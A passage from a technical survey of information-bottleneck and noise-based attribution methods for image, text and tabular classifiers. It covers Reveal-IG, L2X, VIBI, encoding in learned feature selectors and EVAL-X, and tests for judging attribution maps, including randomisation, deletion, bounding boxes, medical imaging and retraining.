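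Guan and colleagues then compared four models on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. BERT's accuracy was 93.2%. An LSTM, a small transformer and a convolutional network scored between 82.0% and 84.9%. In one review sentence, BERT discarded words such as "to" and "it" in early layers and kept "charm" and "memorable" until the end, while the LSTM concentrated on the first half of the sentence and lost "memorable". Guan and colleagues attribute BERT's accuracy partly to its ability to discard meaningless words, an ability they credit to pre-training. The maps are consistent with this explanation, but BERT also differs from the other models in size and architecture.

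The maps can also help with tuning. In the small transformer, the strongest weight penalty left only the word "rare" in the last hidden layer, and halving the penalty added "charm". Guan and colleagues concluded that the penalty was too strong, and these models did have lower accuracy.

A further analysis tries to identify which attributes of a word a layer uses. For the word "unhappiness", it compares the log probability of that word given the hidden state with the average for words that share an attribute, such as negative emotion. If we put the fitted normal distribution into this formula, the difference becomes

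average squared distance between "unhappiness" and the attribute's words / (2σᵢ²)

The distances come from the embedding table, and the layer affects only σᵢ, so within one model the attributes must have the same order at every layer. The differences also shrink automatically as later layers tolerate more noise, so their decline is not separate evidence that later layers rely more on attributes.

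Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, build the measure into DeepNLPVis, an interactive tool for debugging text classifiers. They object that the amount of noise a word tolerates does not show which class the word supports, so they also add the fitted noise to the word's hidden representation and record the average change in the prediction score. If the score for a class falls, they count the word as evidence for that class. In one misclassified news item, the model had linked "google" to science and technology, although "ipo" in the same text suggested business.

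This sign can be wrong because the noise varies a word's contribution without removing it. In a linear model, the average change would be zero for every word. Suppose a classifier applies a sigmoid to the sum of two contributions, +4 from one word and −1 from another, giving a score of 0.95. If noise changes the second contribution with a standard deviation of 2, the average score falls to 0.87. The tool would then count the second word as evidence for the class, although the word is evidence against it. Replacing the word and running the classifier again is a more direct check.

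### Counting "knowledge points" in distilled networks

Knowledge distillation trains a student network to reproduce the features or outputs of a teacher network. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification*, use tolerated noise to study why distillation can work better than training from scratch. They divide each image into 16 × 16 cells and fit one σ per cell. A cell is a "knowledge point" if its entropy is more than 0.2 below the average of the background. With natural logarithms, such a cell tolerates at least 18% less noise than a typical background cell.

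The results depend on how the teacher was trained. The table shows the average number of knowledge points on the object per image, measured at the first fully connected layer of VGG-16.

| Teacher and images | Student | Same network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on ImageNet, bird photos | 43.8 | 22.5 |
| Trained from scratch, bird photos | 29.6 | 22.5 |
| Trained from scratch, land mammals | 36.0 | 36.5 |

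The first comparison mixes the effect of distillation with that of the teacher's additional training data. Without pre-training, the advantage is much smaller on the birds and disappears on the mammals. The share of knowledge points on the object still rises slightly for the mammals, from 81% to 84%. When Zhang and colleagues distilled only the ten output values of a ten-class model, the student had fewer knowledge points than the network trained from scratch, both on the object and in the background. They apply their explanation only to distillation from hidden features, and suggest that distillation from a small output mainly directs training towards easy examples.

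Zhang and colleagues also tracked the knowledge points during training. The students with a pre-trained VGG-16 teacher kept 66% of the points on the object they had used at any stage, compared with 50% when training from scratch. They interpret this as a more direct path to the final features. Their measure of quality is the share of points on the object, so a network scores lower for using the background even when the background helps to identify the class.

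### Reveal-IG

Tolerated noise has no sign and describes a hidden feature, so it cannot show whether a pixel raised or lowered the class score. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, use noise on the input to explain the output directly. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts with pure noise, gradually concentrates it around the image, and assigns each pixel its share of the resulting change in the average output.

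Let G be the average of the class score f(z) when each zᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². At the start, every μᵢ is 0 and every σᵢ is 1, which matches the scale of normalised images. At the end, μᵢ equals the pixel value xᵢ and σᵢ is 0.25. With ℓᵢ = log σᵢ² and t running from 0 to 1 along this path, the score of pixel i is

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [ ∂G/∂μᵢ · dμᵢ/dt + ∂G/∂ℓᵢ · dℓᵢ/dt ] dt

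The first term is the effect of moving the mean, and the second is the effect of reducing the noise. For the linear feature with weights 2, 1 and 0.1, the second term is zero and the score is wᵢxᵢ. An input of (0.5, −1, 3) therefore gets scores of 1, −1 and 0.3.

The scores add up to the change in the expected output along the path. Some noise remains at the end, so the final expected output differs from the exact output. Take the model f(z) = z² and the input 0.5. The expected output falls from 1 under pure noise to 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125 at the end of the path, so the input's score is −0.6875. The exact output is 0.25, and the score does not account for the difference of 0.0625.

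Integrated Gradients follows a single path of images, so the model's behavior anywhere along that path affects the map, even far from the image being explained. In a test with two inputs, Murphy and Shrestha moved a bump in the model's output around a circle while the explained point stayed fixed. The Integrated Gradients scores changed sharply whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to the point. Reveal-IG showed a weaker effect because it averages over a wide area early in the path.

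For photographs, Murphy and Shrestha used 1,000 ImageNet images and two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. The "size" columns rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores, while the "positive" columns rank only pixels with positive scores.

| Method | ResNet-50, size | ResNet-50, positive | ViT-B/16, size | ViT-B/16, positive |
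|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.164 | 0.209 |
| Guided IG (path avoids steep gradients) | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.225 | 0.243 |
| IDG (weights the path by how fast the output changes) | 0.177 | 0.100 | 0.280 | 0.260 |
| Blur-IG (path from blurred to sharp) | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.366 | 0.269 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.377 | 0.495 |

Without the sign, Reveal-IG and Blur-IG are equal within the margin of error on both classifiers. With the sign, Reveal-IG scores about twice as high as the best competitor. This suggests that Reveal-IG is better at separating evidence for the class from evidence against it.

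A second test of the sign is less encouraging. Murphy and Shrestha removed random sets of pixels and correlated the summed scores of each set with the change in output. Reveal-IG had the highest correlation, but it was only 0.08 on both classifiers, compared with 0.04 and 0.03 for Guided IG. The summed score of a set of pixels is therefore a very poor predictor of how the output changes when we remove that set.

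Much of the improvement comes from the noise that remains at the end. On ResNet-50, the result for positive scores fell from 0.234 to 0.124 when Murphy and Shrestha reduced the final σ from 0.25 to 1/256. Less noise brings the sum closer to the exact output but makes the map worse. They compared the settings on the same images they used for the main results, so the reported lead may be slightly too high. But even the worst setting gave a better result for positive scores than any competitor.

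For tabular data, Reveal-IG uses values from the dataset instead of normal noise. It starts by sampling each feature from close to its overall distribution, then gradually gives more weight to values near the observed one. This doesn't require the model's gradient, so it also works for decision trees. But it draws each feature independently, so it can produce implausible combinations, as independent pixel noise does.

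Murphy and Shrestha tested this version on small neural networks that predict bicycle rentals, Californian house prices and wine quality. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, was better than Reveal-IG at identifying which features raise or lower the prediction on all three datasets. On the bicycle data, Reveal-IG was slightly better at finding a few features that preserve the prediction, but it was worse on the other two datasets. When the input changed slightly, Reveal-IG's scores changed less than KernelSHAP's, by factors of 1.3 to 1.8.

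An image explanation takes about 1.1 seconds on ResNet-50, roughly seven times as long as Integrated Gradients, because each of the 50 steps uses ten noisy images. On the bicycle data, Reveal-IG takes about 1.5 seconds per prediction, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP is therefore the better default for tabular data unless stable scores are worth the extra time.

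## Training a selector, or the model itself, to use few bits

Most of the methods so far compute each explanation from scratch. A trained selector, such as Dabkowski and Gal's mask network or the readout version of the internal bottleneck, needs only one forward pass per explanation. Training on a dataset also suits mutual information better, because mutual information is an average over inputs. A selector can optimise a bound on that average, whereas a mask fitted to one image can optimise only a single term.

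### Learning to Explain

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduces L2X, which trains a selector to keep k features of each input, where the user chooses k. L2X trains the selector to maximise the mutual information I(X_S;Y), where X_S is the set of features kept and Y is a label drawn at random from the model's output probabilities.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for each input x, the best selector keeps the set S that minimizes the cross-entropy between the model's output for x and the output given only x_S. Suppose the model gives a review a 90% probability of being positive. If the probability given only five of its words is 80%, the cross-entropy is 0.52 bits, and if it is 50%, the cross-entropy is 1 bit. The lowest possible value is 0.47 bits, the entropy of the model's output for the full review.

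The output given only x_S is unknown, so L2X trains a second network, the predictor q, to estimate it from the masked input, in which zeros replace the removed features. Both networks train together on

maximise the average over x and S of Σ_y p(y|x) log q(y|x_S)

where p(y|x) is the output of the model we want to explain. Any error in q can only lower this average, which makes it a lower bound on the mutual information, up to a constant. Training requires only inputs and the model's outputs for them, so L2X works for any classifier, including one whose weights and gradients are inaccessible.

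Choosing features has no useful gradient, because a small change in the selector's weights either leaves the chosen set as it is or abruptly swaps one feature for another. L2X avoids this with the Gumbel-softmax trick. Suppose the selector assigns probabilities p of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three features. To pick one feature with these probabilities, we can draw a number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each feature, compute Gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ), and take the feature with the largest ln pᵢ + Gᵢ. L2X replaces this last step with a softmax at temperature τ:

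Cᵢ = exp[(ln pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ] / Σⱼ exp[(ln pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ]

If the draws are G = (0.2, 1.1, −0.3), the second feature is selected. At τ = 1 the mask C is (0.37, 0.54, 0.09), and at τ = 0.1, the value L2X uses, it is (0.02, 0.98, 0.00). The draws don't depend on the selector's weights, so gradients can pass through C to p. To select k features, L2X repeats the draw k times and takes each feature's largest value of C across the draws. After training, it takes the k features with the highest p.

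Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a convolutional network that classifies IMDB film reviews. They kept ten words per review, set the rest to zero, and ran the original network on the result. The network gave these ten words the same label as the full review in over 90% of cases. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the network's label 84.4% of the time, slightly more than the 83.3% that earlier work had reported for people who read the whole review. The selector receives the full text before choosing, so it can leave out words that favor the other label.

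### Adding a compression term

L2X limits the number of features but puts no price on information. Bang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, add one. Their method, VIBI, selects chunks such as words or image patches. With Z as the mask and T as the masked input, the objective is

maximise I(T;Y) − β I(X;T)

The second term, I(X;T), is intractable, so VIBI uses the upper bound I(X;Z) + H(X). H(X) is constant, and I(X;Z) is at most the average of KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)), where r is a fixed reference distribution. At β = 0, VIBI reduces to L2X.

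This bound is a poor measure of how much information the explanation contains. For discrete inputs such as words, I(X;T) is at most H(X) for every selector, and the bound is never tighter than that. The KL term measures how much the choice of positions depends on the input, but not how much information the kept values carry. A selector that always keeps the first five words has I(X;Z) = 0, yet it passes on all the information in those words. Bang and colleagues want the compression term to discourage redundant explanations such as "great, great", but the term does not measure whether two kept words are the same.

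Experiments by Bang and colleagues also show that the softmax lets information leak. During training, the unselected patches have small mask values instead of zero, so the predictor can still use them. They compared the predictor's accuracy with these soft masks and with hard masks, which set the unselected patches to zero. The table shows how often the predictor reproduced the label of an MNIST classifier from a few of the 49 patches in each image.

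| Patches kept | L2X, soft mask | L2X, hard mask | VIBI, soft mask | VIBI, hard mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.3% | 65.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |
| 6 | 95.7% | 51.1% | 95.6% | 70.1% |
| 10 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 96.7% | 93.3% |

Leakage probably isn't the only cause of the drop. Accuracy with hard masks is lower for six patches than for four, even though six contain more of the digit, perhaps because the predictor never trained on hard masks. VIBI loses less accuracy than L2X on MNIST. On IMDB the difference is smaller, and L2X does better in one of four settings. Anyone who uses either method should report accuracy with hard masks, since these match what the reader sees.

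In both methods, the model affects the selector only through its outputs on complete inputs. Suppose one classifier recognises cows by their bodies and another by the pasture, and every cow in the dataset stands in a pasture. If the two classifiers always give the same outputs, L2X has identical training data for both and cannot distinguish them. *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining (XCR)* (2022) reports that replacing the model's outputs with the true labels in VIBI produces similar or better features. Using the labels is useful for finding predictive features, but the result suggests that the selections may describe the dataset as much as the model.

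### Selections that encode the answer

The predictor receives both the values the selector kept and their positions. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the predictor can infer the answer from the positions alone.

In a simple example, each image has three pixels. The left and right pixels are always grey, with a value of 0.5. The middle pixel is 1 in class A and −1 in class B, and the two classes are equally common. A selector that may keep only one pixel should keep the middle one, but it could instead keep the left pixel for class A and the right pixel for class B. The predictor then receives (0.5, 0, 0) for every A and (0, 0, 0.5) for every B, and quickly learns to tell them apart. Its accuracy is 100%, as it would be with the middle pixel, although the explanation shows a grey pixel that contains no information about the class.

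The L2X theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns the model's output given x_S for a set S chosen in advance. Half of all images with a grey left pixel belong to class A, so the left pixel provides 0 bits when S is fixed. But the predictor learns the probability of A among images for which the selector chose the left pixel. That probability is 1, so the selection provides 1 bit.

If the penalty depends on the number of kept pixels, encoding the label in the selection can even incur a smaller penalty than selecting the actual evidence. In the example, the selector could keep the left pixel for class A and nothing for class B, an average of half a pixel per input. Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal selector keeps at most one feature per input. They also show that when the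 label is uncertain, the positions of the kept features can encode the class probabilities. Choosing 4 of 49 patches allows 211,876 different selections, or 17.7 bits, while the identity of a digit takes only 3.32 bits. VIBI's compression term penalizes these bits, but it applies the same penalty when positions vary because the evidence appears in different places in different images.

Jointly trained selectors can also leave out a feature that decides which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting mortality in patients with chest pain. Heart imaging may be the best predictor if a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful if the result is normal. The selector can use the troponin value to decide which image to keep, and the predictor can infer the value from which image it receives. The explanation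 then never includes troponin, although it matters for every patient.

Chen and colleagues had tested L2X on artificial data with such a switch, and L2X outperformed the other methods. However, they scored each method by the median rank it gave the five relevant features. A method that ranks the switch last of all ten features still gets the best possible median, 3, if it ranks the other four relevant features first.

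### Judging selections with a predictor trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues propose scoring selections with a separate predictor, EVAL-X, which never trains on the selector's masks. It trains on images in which a coin flip decides whether to keep each feature. In the three-pixel example, the left pixel appears alone equally often for both classes, so EVAL-X learns to output 50% for it. The encoding selector then does no better than chance, while keeping the middle pixel still gives 100%.

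The same idea can prevent encoding during training. REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks and its selector to choose masks on which that predictor does well, so the predictor cannot learn a code from the selector's masks. To check that any improvement came from this change, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which optimises the selector in the same way but trains the predictor on the selector's masks, as the earlier method INVASE does. The table shows the results on MNIST, where a network that receives the whole image is 97.8% accurate.

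| Selector | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

No single pixel can identify a handwritten digit with 96% accuracy, so L2X must have encoded the digit in the pixel's position. BASE-X kept only a few pixels or none for the digits 1 and 7. The comparison is somewhat unfair to L2X, because Jethani and colleagues used the smallest selection that kept each method's own accuracy within 5% of the full network's, which favours settings that encode the digit. When Chen and colleagues ran the original classifier, which had never trained with the selector, on four patches chosen by L2X, it distinguished threes from eights with 95.8% accuracy.

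On artificial data with a switch, REAL-X always selected the switch, while the other methods did so between 24% and 62% of the time. However, up to 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE. On chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy in detecting an enlarged heart fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, barely above chance. Two radiologists ranked the selections of all four methods on 50 X-rays and almost always put REAL-X first.

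A predictor trained on coin-flip masks gets little training on small selections. For MNIST images, the masks keep about 392 of the 784 pixels, with a standard deviation of 14, so they practically never keep fifty or fewer. The predictor's outputs for such small selections are therefore extrapolations. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained on individual feature subsets and found similar results, but with hundreds of pixels, this check can cover only a tiny share of the subsets. Training on masks of many sizes would be a sensible precaution.

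EVAL-X also estimates the label probabilities in the data given the kept features, so, like conditional removal, it can assign importance to features that the model ignores. To explain a particular model, we should at least train EVAL-X on the model's outputs instead of the true labels, and test the selections on the model itself.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define an explanation as encoding if knowing which features the selector chose helps to predict the label even after we know those features' values. They prove that EVAL-X does not always rank explanations that avoid encoding above those that use it. The same is true of ROAR, whose model is retrained on the masked inputs and can learn the code, and of a third score, FRESH.

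A small example shows how an encoding selector can score well on EVAL-X. Suppose one feature always equals the label, and two others, x₁ and x₂, each equal it 80% of the time, independently. A selector reads the label from the first feature but hides that feature, keeping x₁ if it is correct and x₂ otherwise. A predictor that outputs whichever value it receives is right 96% of the time, because it fails only when both x₁ and x₂ are wrong. Always keeping x₁ involves no encoding but gives only 80%. The kept feature is real evidence about the label, but the selector chose it to match the label it had read from the first feature.

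Puli and colleagues propose a score, STRIPE-X, that ranks such cases correctly. They use it to find encoding in a large language model's explanations for the sentiment of film reviews. Encoding is therefore not limited to selectors trained together with a predictor.

### Masks fitted to one input

Fitting a mask to a single image leaves the model's weights fixed, so the mask and the model cannot develop a shared code. If a classifier of the three-pixel images uses only the middle pixel, keeping the left pixel and replacing the middle one with noise makes its output unreliable, so the distortion is high. Dabkowski and Gal's selector and the readout network cannot develop a shared code with the classifier either, because both train against a fixed one.

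The mask can still carry information of its own, because a trained classifier responds to shapes without having to learn a new code. For example, an unconstrained pixel mask drew the outlines of a second barn. The mask can also select evidence that matches a known answer, as when the per-image fit of Schulz and colleagues removes evidence for competing classes. Measuring distortion as a squared change in the score reduces this problem.

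We can test whether the predicted class comes from the mask's shape by applying the mask to an image of a different class. In the three-pixel example, a predictor that has learned the code predicts "A" when only the left pixel is visible and "B" when only the middle one is, whatever the image's true class. For photographs, we could apply a mask fitted to a sheep to photos of cars and streets. If the classifier still often returns "sheep", the mask's outline is part of the evidence. This test doesn't detect masks that select real but one-sided evidence.

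### Models trained with the bottleneck inside

A model can also be trained with the bottleneck built in, as in the noisy networks of Alemi and colleagues. Murphy and Bassett (2023) did this for tabular data in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* describes their method as measuring the importance of features by restricting what the model receives about each one. If every column passes through its own noisy channel, that channel's KL term limits how many bits the model can use about the column. A channel that receives only one column also cannot encode an answer found in the others.

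*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) limits the information that patches of an image exchange in a vision transformer. Attention is the only step that passes such information. The study used ViT-Tiny, a small transformer with 12 blocks and three attention heads per block, and put a bottleneck after each of the 36 heads. A small network turns the head's update for a patch into a mean and a variance, the bottleneck draws a noisy message from the normal distribution with these parameters, and a second network turns the message back into an update. The training loss is

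cross-entropy + β Σ KL(message distribution ‖ N(0,1))

where the sum runs over all patches and heads. At a very high β, attention transmits nothing and each patch is processed on its own, before the model averages the patches to classify the image.

The study trained a separate model for each value of β on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table converts the reported KL from nats to bits for an image of 196 patches.

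| Information passed between patches | Bits per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (no attention) | 0 | 69.2% |
| About 1 nat per ten patches | about 28 | about 70–71% |
| About 1 nat per patch | about 280 | about 72–73% |
| No penalty, but bottlenecks in place | not limited | about 77% |
| Unmodified transformer | not measured | 78.2% |

Over much of the range, accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the KL, so each further point of accuracy requires several times as many bits. The KL is again only an upper bound on the information.

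Strong limits also make the model easier to study. At β = 10, only one of the 36 heads transmits anything, and 99% of patches receive less than 0.5 nats. This head appears to mark patches that belong to a repeated pattern. In a test of this idea, copying a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places in the same image shifted the head's message further with each increase. Models trained from three different random starting points all developed such a head.

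A map of these bits shows which patches receive information from the rest of the image. It is not an attribution map for the decision, because the penalty does not apply to what a patch contributes on its own. In the model without attention, every patch scores zero bits, but the patches still determine the class, with 69.2% accuracy.

Because the model trains with the noise, the bits describe a channel that it uses for its predictions. But if a hospital already uses a classifier, training a second one with bottlenecks does not explain the first one's decisions. The bottlenecks also lower accuracy by about one percentage point, even without a penalty, and each information limit requires another 1,000 epochs of training.

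We also don't know how much of what we learn from a strongly limited model applies to a less limited one. When the study compared the heads' messages across its models, the repetition head at β = 10 had weaker counterparts at β = 4 and β = 1. But the four active heads at β = 4 had few close matches among the fourteen at β = 1, so even a moderate change in the limit can change how the model divides work among its heads.

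## Testing whether the map is right

A map can look convincing and still be wrong, and no single test is enough to show that it is right. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work. Randomising the model's weights takes only a few extra fits and can quickly rule out a method. Removing image regions takes hundreds of model runs per image, comparing maps with marked regions requires annotations, and retraining requires a new model for each amount of the image removed.

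### Randomising the weights

If a map explains what a model has learned, it should change when we replace the model's weights with random ones. Schulz and colleagues ran this check on 200 ImageNet images. They randomised more and more of the network, starting with the last layer, and used SSIM to measure how similar each new map was to the original. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images.

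Randomising only the final layer lowered the average similarity of the bottleneck maps by about 0.4. It fell further for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Maps from guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) stayed similar even when much of the network was random, so they are poor evidence of what the model has learned.

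A drop of 0.4 leaves a similarity of about 0.6. Some similarity is expected because the activations at the bottleneck are the same as before, and the score in bits depends on how unusual they are. If the trade-off weight is far too low, the map should hardly change, because the fit contributes almost nothing to it. The check can therefore also reveal a badly chosen weight.

Random noise in the fit also lowers the similarity between maps, so we should first compare several maps of the unchanged model. Once the randomisation reaches layers before the bottleneck, we must also re-estimate the means and standard deviations. Schulz and colleagues did not retrain the readout network after randomising the weights, and they rely little on that network's result.

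Passing this test is weak evidence that a map is accurate. A map of fresh random numbers would pass easily.

### Removing regions in both orders

The deletion test removes the highest-scoring tiles first, but a classifier can also fail because the removed tiles form a disruptive pattern. Schulz and colleagues therefore ran a second test, removing the lowest-scoring tiles first. In both tests they replaced one tile at a time with a constant value and recorded the class probability, scaled so that 1 is the average for original images and 0 is the average for fully degraded ones. The degradation score is the area between the two probability curves. It is high if the probability falls quickly when the highest-scoring tiles are removed first and slowly when the lowest-scoring tiles are removed first. A random ranking gets 0.

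The test used the full ImageNet validation set. The table shows the results at the published trade-off weight of 10/k, along with a comparison to human-drawn boxes.

| Method | ResNet-50, 8×8 tiles | ResNet-50, 14×14 tiles | VGG-16, 8×8 tiles | VGG-16, 14×14 tiles | Boxes, ResNet-50 | Boxes, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, fitted per image | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
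| Bottleneck, readout network | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.460 | 0.493 | 0.388 | 0.373 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Occlusion, 8×8 patches | 0.162 | 0.130 | 0.267 | 0.258 | 0.296 | 0.312 |
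| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

On ResNet-50, the per-image bottleneck and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, perform almost equally well. The bottleneck leads by 0.007 with small tiles and trails by 0.006 with larger ones. On VGG-16, the bottleneck leads by 0.027 with small tiles and 0.009 with larger ones.

Guided backpropagation beats Integrated Gradients in all four columns, although its maps hardly change when the model's weights are randomised. A method with a good degradation score therefore still needs the randomisation check. Guided backpropagation tends to highlight edges, and removing tiles with many edges may be enough to disrupt a classifier.

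The score also depends on whether a map highlights all the redundant evidence. Suppose an image has four tiles, A, B, C and D, and the class score is 1 as long as A or B is visible. A map that highlights both A and B gets a degradation score of 0.5. A map that highlights only A, with the other three tied at zero, gets 0.25 on average, even though A alone is enough for the decision. The two maps differ only when the highest-scoring tiles are removed first. The relevant curve for a map meant to show a sufficient region is the one for removing the lowest-scoring tiles first, so evaluations should report both curves separately.

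Removing regions in order of their scores tests only the ranking, while Sensitivity-n also tests the size of the scores. Schulz and colleagues set n randomly chosen pixels to zero and recorded the drop in the raw class score. They did this for 100 sets of pixels at each value of n and correlated the drops with the summed scores of the removed pixels, averaging over 1,000 images. A high correlation means that regions with twice the score tend to matter about twice as much.

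Removing individual pixels gave correlations below about 0.1 for all methods, so the test hardly distinguished them. Removing 8 × 8 tiles raised the correlations to as much as 0.3, and the bottleneck had the highest correlation on both networks once the tiles covered more than about 2,000 of the 50,176 pixels. But bits of information are not shares of the class score, so even an exact measurement of information need not give a correlation of 1.

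### Tests that repeat the method's objective

Occlusion with 8 × 8 patches scored perfectly on Sensitivity-n when only a few tiles were removed. This is unsurprising, because occlusion scores a tile by removing it and measuring the drop in the class score, as the test does. Its maps had the lowest degradation scores in the table apart from random maps.

Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE) has a similar advantage in the test that Macdonald and colleagues used. The test restores the components of a random image in order of their score and records the distortion. RDE is fitted to minimise that same distortion, using the same noise.

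Macdonald and colleagues compared RDE with seven other methods, including LRP, SHAP and LIME, on 50 images from each dataset. On MNIST, the distortion fell fastest for RDE. On STL-10, RDE also had the fastest drop while few components were in place, but it did not have the lowest distortion at every rate. They explain that RDE produces sparse maps and is not designed for high rates. The test also restores tied components in random order, including all those with a mask value of zero.

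The result still shows that the optimisation worked. This was not certain, because RDE relaxes the original problem and approximates the distortion. The result is much weaker evidence that RDE is better than the other methods at finding the regions the model relies on. Because the test is so close to RDE's objective, a poor result would have been more informative than a good one.

The bottleneck's degradation scores have a related problem, because Schulz and colleagues tuned its settings on this same test. The listed values for learning rate, trade-off weight, number of steps, batch size and blur allow 3,024 combinations. The competing methods ran with the settings their developers had suggested. Sampling error should be small with a full validation set, but a lead of 0.007 could easily come from the tuning.

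*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) takes a first step towards computing attributions that are optimal for a chosen evaluation metric. Once this is practical, a top score on that metric will only show that someone optimised for it.

To make such comparisons fairer, we can choose the settings on one set of images and test on another, and let every method try the same number of settings. We can also replace the removed regions with something the fit did not use. For example, a mask fitted with Gaussian noise should still do well when blur or an inpainting network fills the gaps. If the ranking of the methods changes with the filling, the test gives no reason to prefer one of them.

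### Agreement with marked regions

The last two columns of the table come from 11,849 ImageNet images with boxes around the labelled object. Schulz and colleagues used only images in which the boxes covered less than a third of the picture. If a box contained n pixels, they took the n highest-scoring pixels of the map and calculated what share of them fell inside the box. The bottleneck scored 0.620 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.468 for Guided Grad-CAM. On VGG-16 it scored 0.593, compared with 0.441 for the best version of LRP.

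These leads are far larger than the ones in the degradation test, and the settings were not tuned on the boxes. The ranking depends on the measure, though. When Schulz and colleagues instead divided the sum of scores inside the box by the total score, plain gradient maps came first on ResNet-50, because a few extreme pixels dominated the sum.

The test measures how well a map locates the object, not whether the model relies on it. If a classifier recognises a tench by the net around it, a correct map highlights the net and gets a low score. A program that outlines objects without running the classifier would get a high score.

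Even when the evidence lies entirely inside the box, a correct map can score badly. Suppose the box covers 10,000 of the 50,176 pixels and the classifier needs only the 1,000 that show the animal's face. If a map highlights these pixels and gives all others zero, the remaining 9,000 of its top 10,000 pixels are picked at random from those tied at zero. About 1,650 of these fall inside the box, so the score is 0.26, less than half of the bottleneck's average. Broad maps that cover the whole object have an advantage here.

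### Chest X-rays and lung scans

In medicine, researchers often compare maps with regions marked by experts. *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests the bottleneck on a classifier for eight findings in chest X-rays and introduces two variants. Inverse IBA looks for regions whose removal destroys the prediction, and Multi-layer IBA keeps only the regions that score above a threshold at three layers.

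The overlap between a map and the experts' boxes is the area they share divided by the area covered by either. The original bottleneck reached 11.4%, the same as a plain gradient map and more than Grad-CAM at 7.7%. Multi-layer IBA reached 18.9%. Inverse IBA reached only 8.8% but did better than the original bottleneck in the deletion test, which is close to what Inverse IBA optimises.

Another comparison in the study matters more for judging such numbers. Khakzar and colleagues trained the classifier twice, once with a standard loss and once with extra weight on the rarer positive labels. The two models were almost equally accurate, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.790 and 0.788 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the overlap of the Inverse IBA maps was 2.4% for the first and 6.5% for the second. The method was the same, so the difference probably reflects what the models learned. A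 map with low overlap may therefore correctly show that a model uses the wrong regions.

Another test used a model that predicts the total severity of COVID-19 damage in six lung regions as one number from 0 to 18. Its training data did not include the scores of individual regions. Even so, the maps had correlations of 0.44 and 0.48 with the severity marked for each region, depending on the loss used for the fit, while random maps had almost none. This suggests that the model adds up local damage, as it should. But severely damaged tissue may also produce unusual activations, so repeating the comparison with mask values instead of bits would be useful.

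In *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021) asked four physicians to compare bottleneck and Grad-CAM maps on 30 lung CT scans. The maps explained a classifier that separates scans with COVID-19 from healthy ones. The physicians preferred the bottleneck maps in the large majority of cases and rated most of them satisfactory at locating the disease. Demir and colleagues add that the bottleneck tends to mark too little of the affected area. We should expect this from a method that keeps only sufficient evidence.

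However, Demir and colleagues removed everything outside the lungs before showing the maps, so neither map could have revealed whether the classifier used a label at the edge of the scan or the patient's position. The classifier was also right on only 74% of the test scans, and some of its errors may have come from relying on something other than the disease. A map that matches the disease very well is therefore not necessarily a good explanation of the classifier. The physicians' ratings are good evidence that the maps help to find lesions, but much weaker evidence that they explain the classifier.

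### Retraining after removal

Removal tests usually give the model images unlike any in its training data. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) avoids this by removing the highest-scoring pixels from all training and test images and training a new model on the altered images. If accuracy drops sharply, the removed pixels contained information about the label that the remaining pixels could not replace.

This describes the dataset, but the original model may have worked differently. If every cow in the dataset stands in a pasture, a new model trained on images with the cows' bodies removed can learn to recognise the pasture instead. Accuracy then stays high, so a map that correctly shows the original classifier relied on the bodies looks wrong. The new model can also infer the class from the shape of the removed area, as predictors trained together with a selector can.

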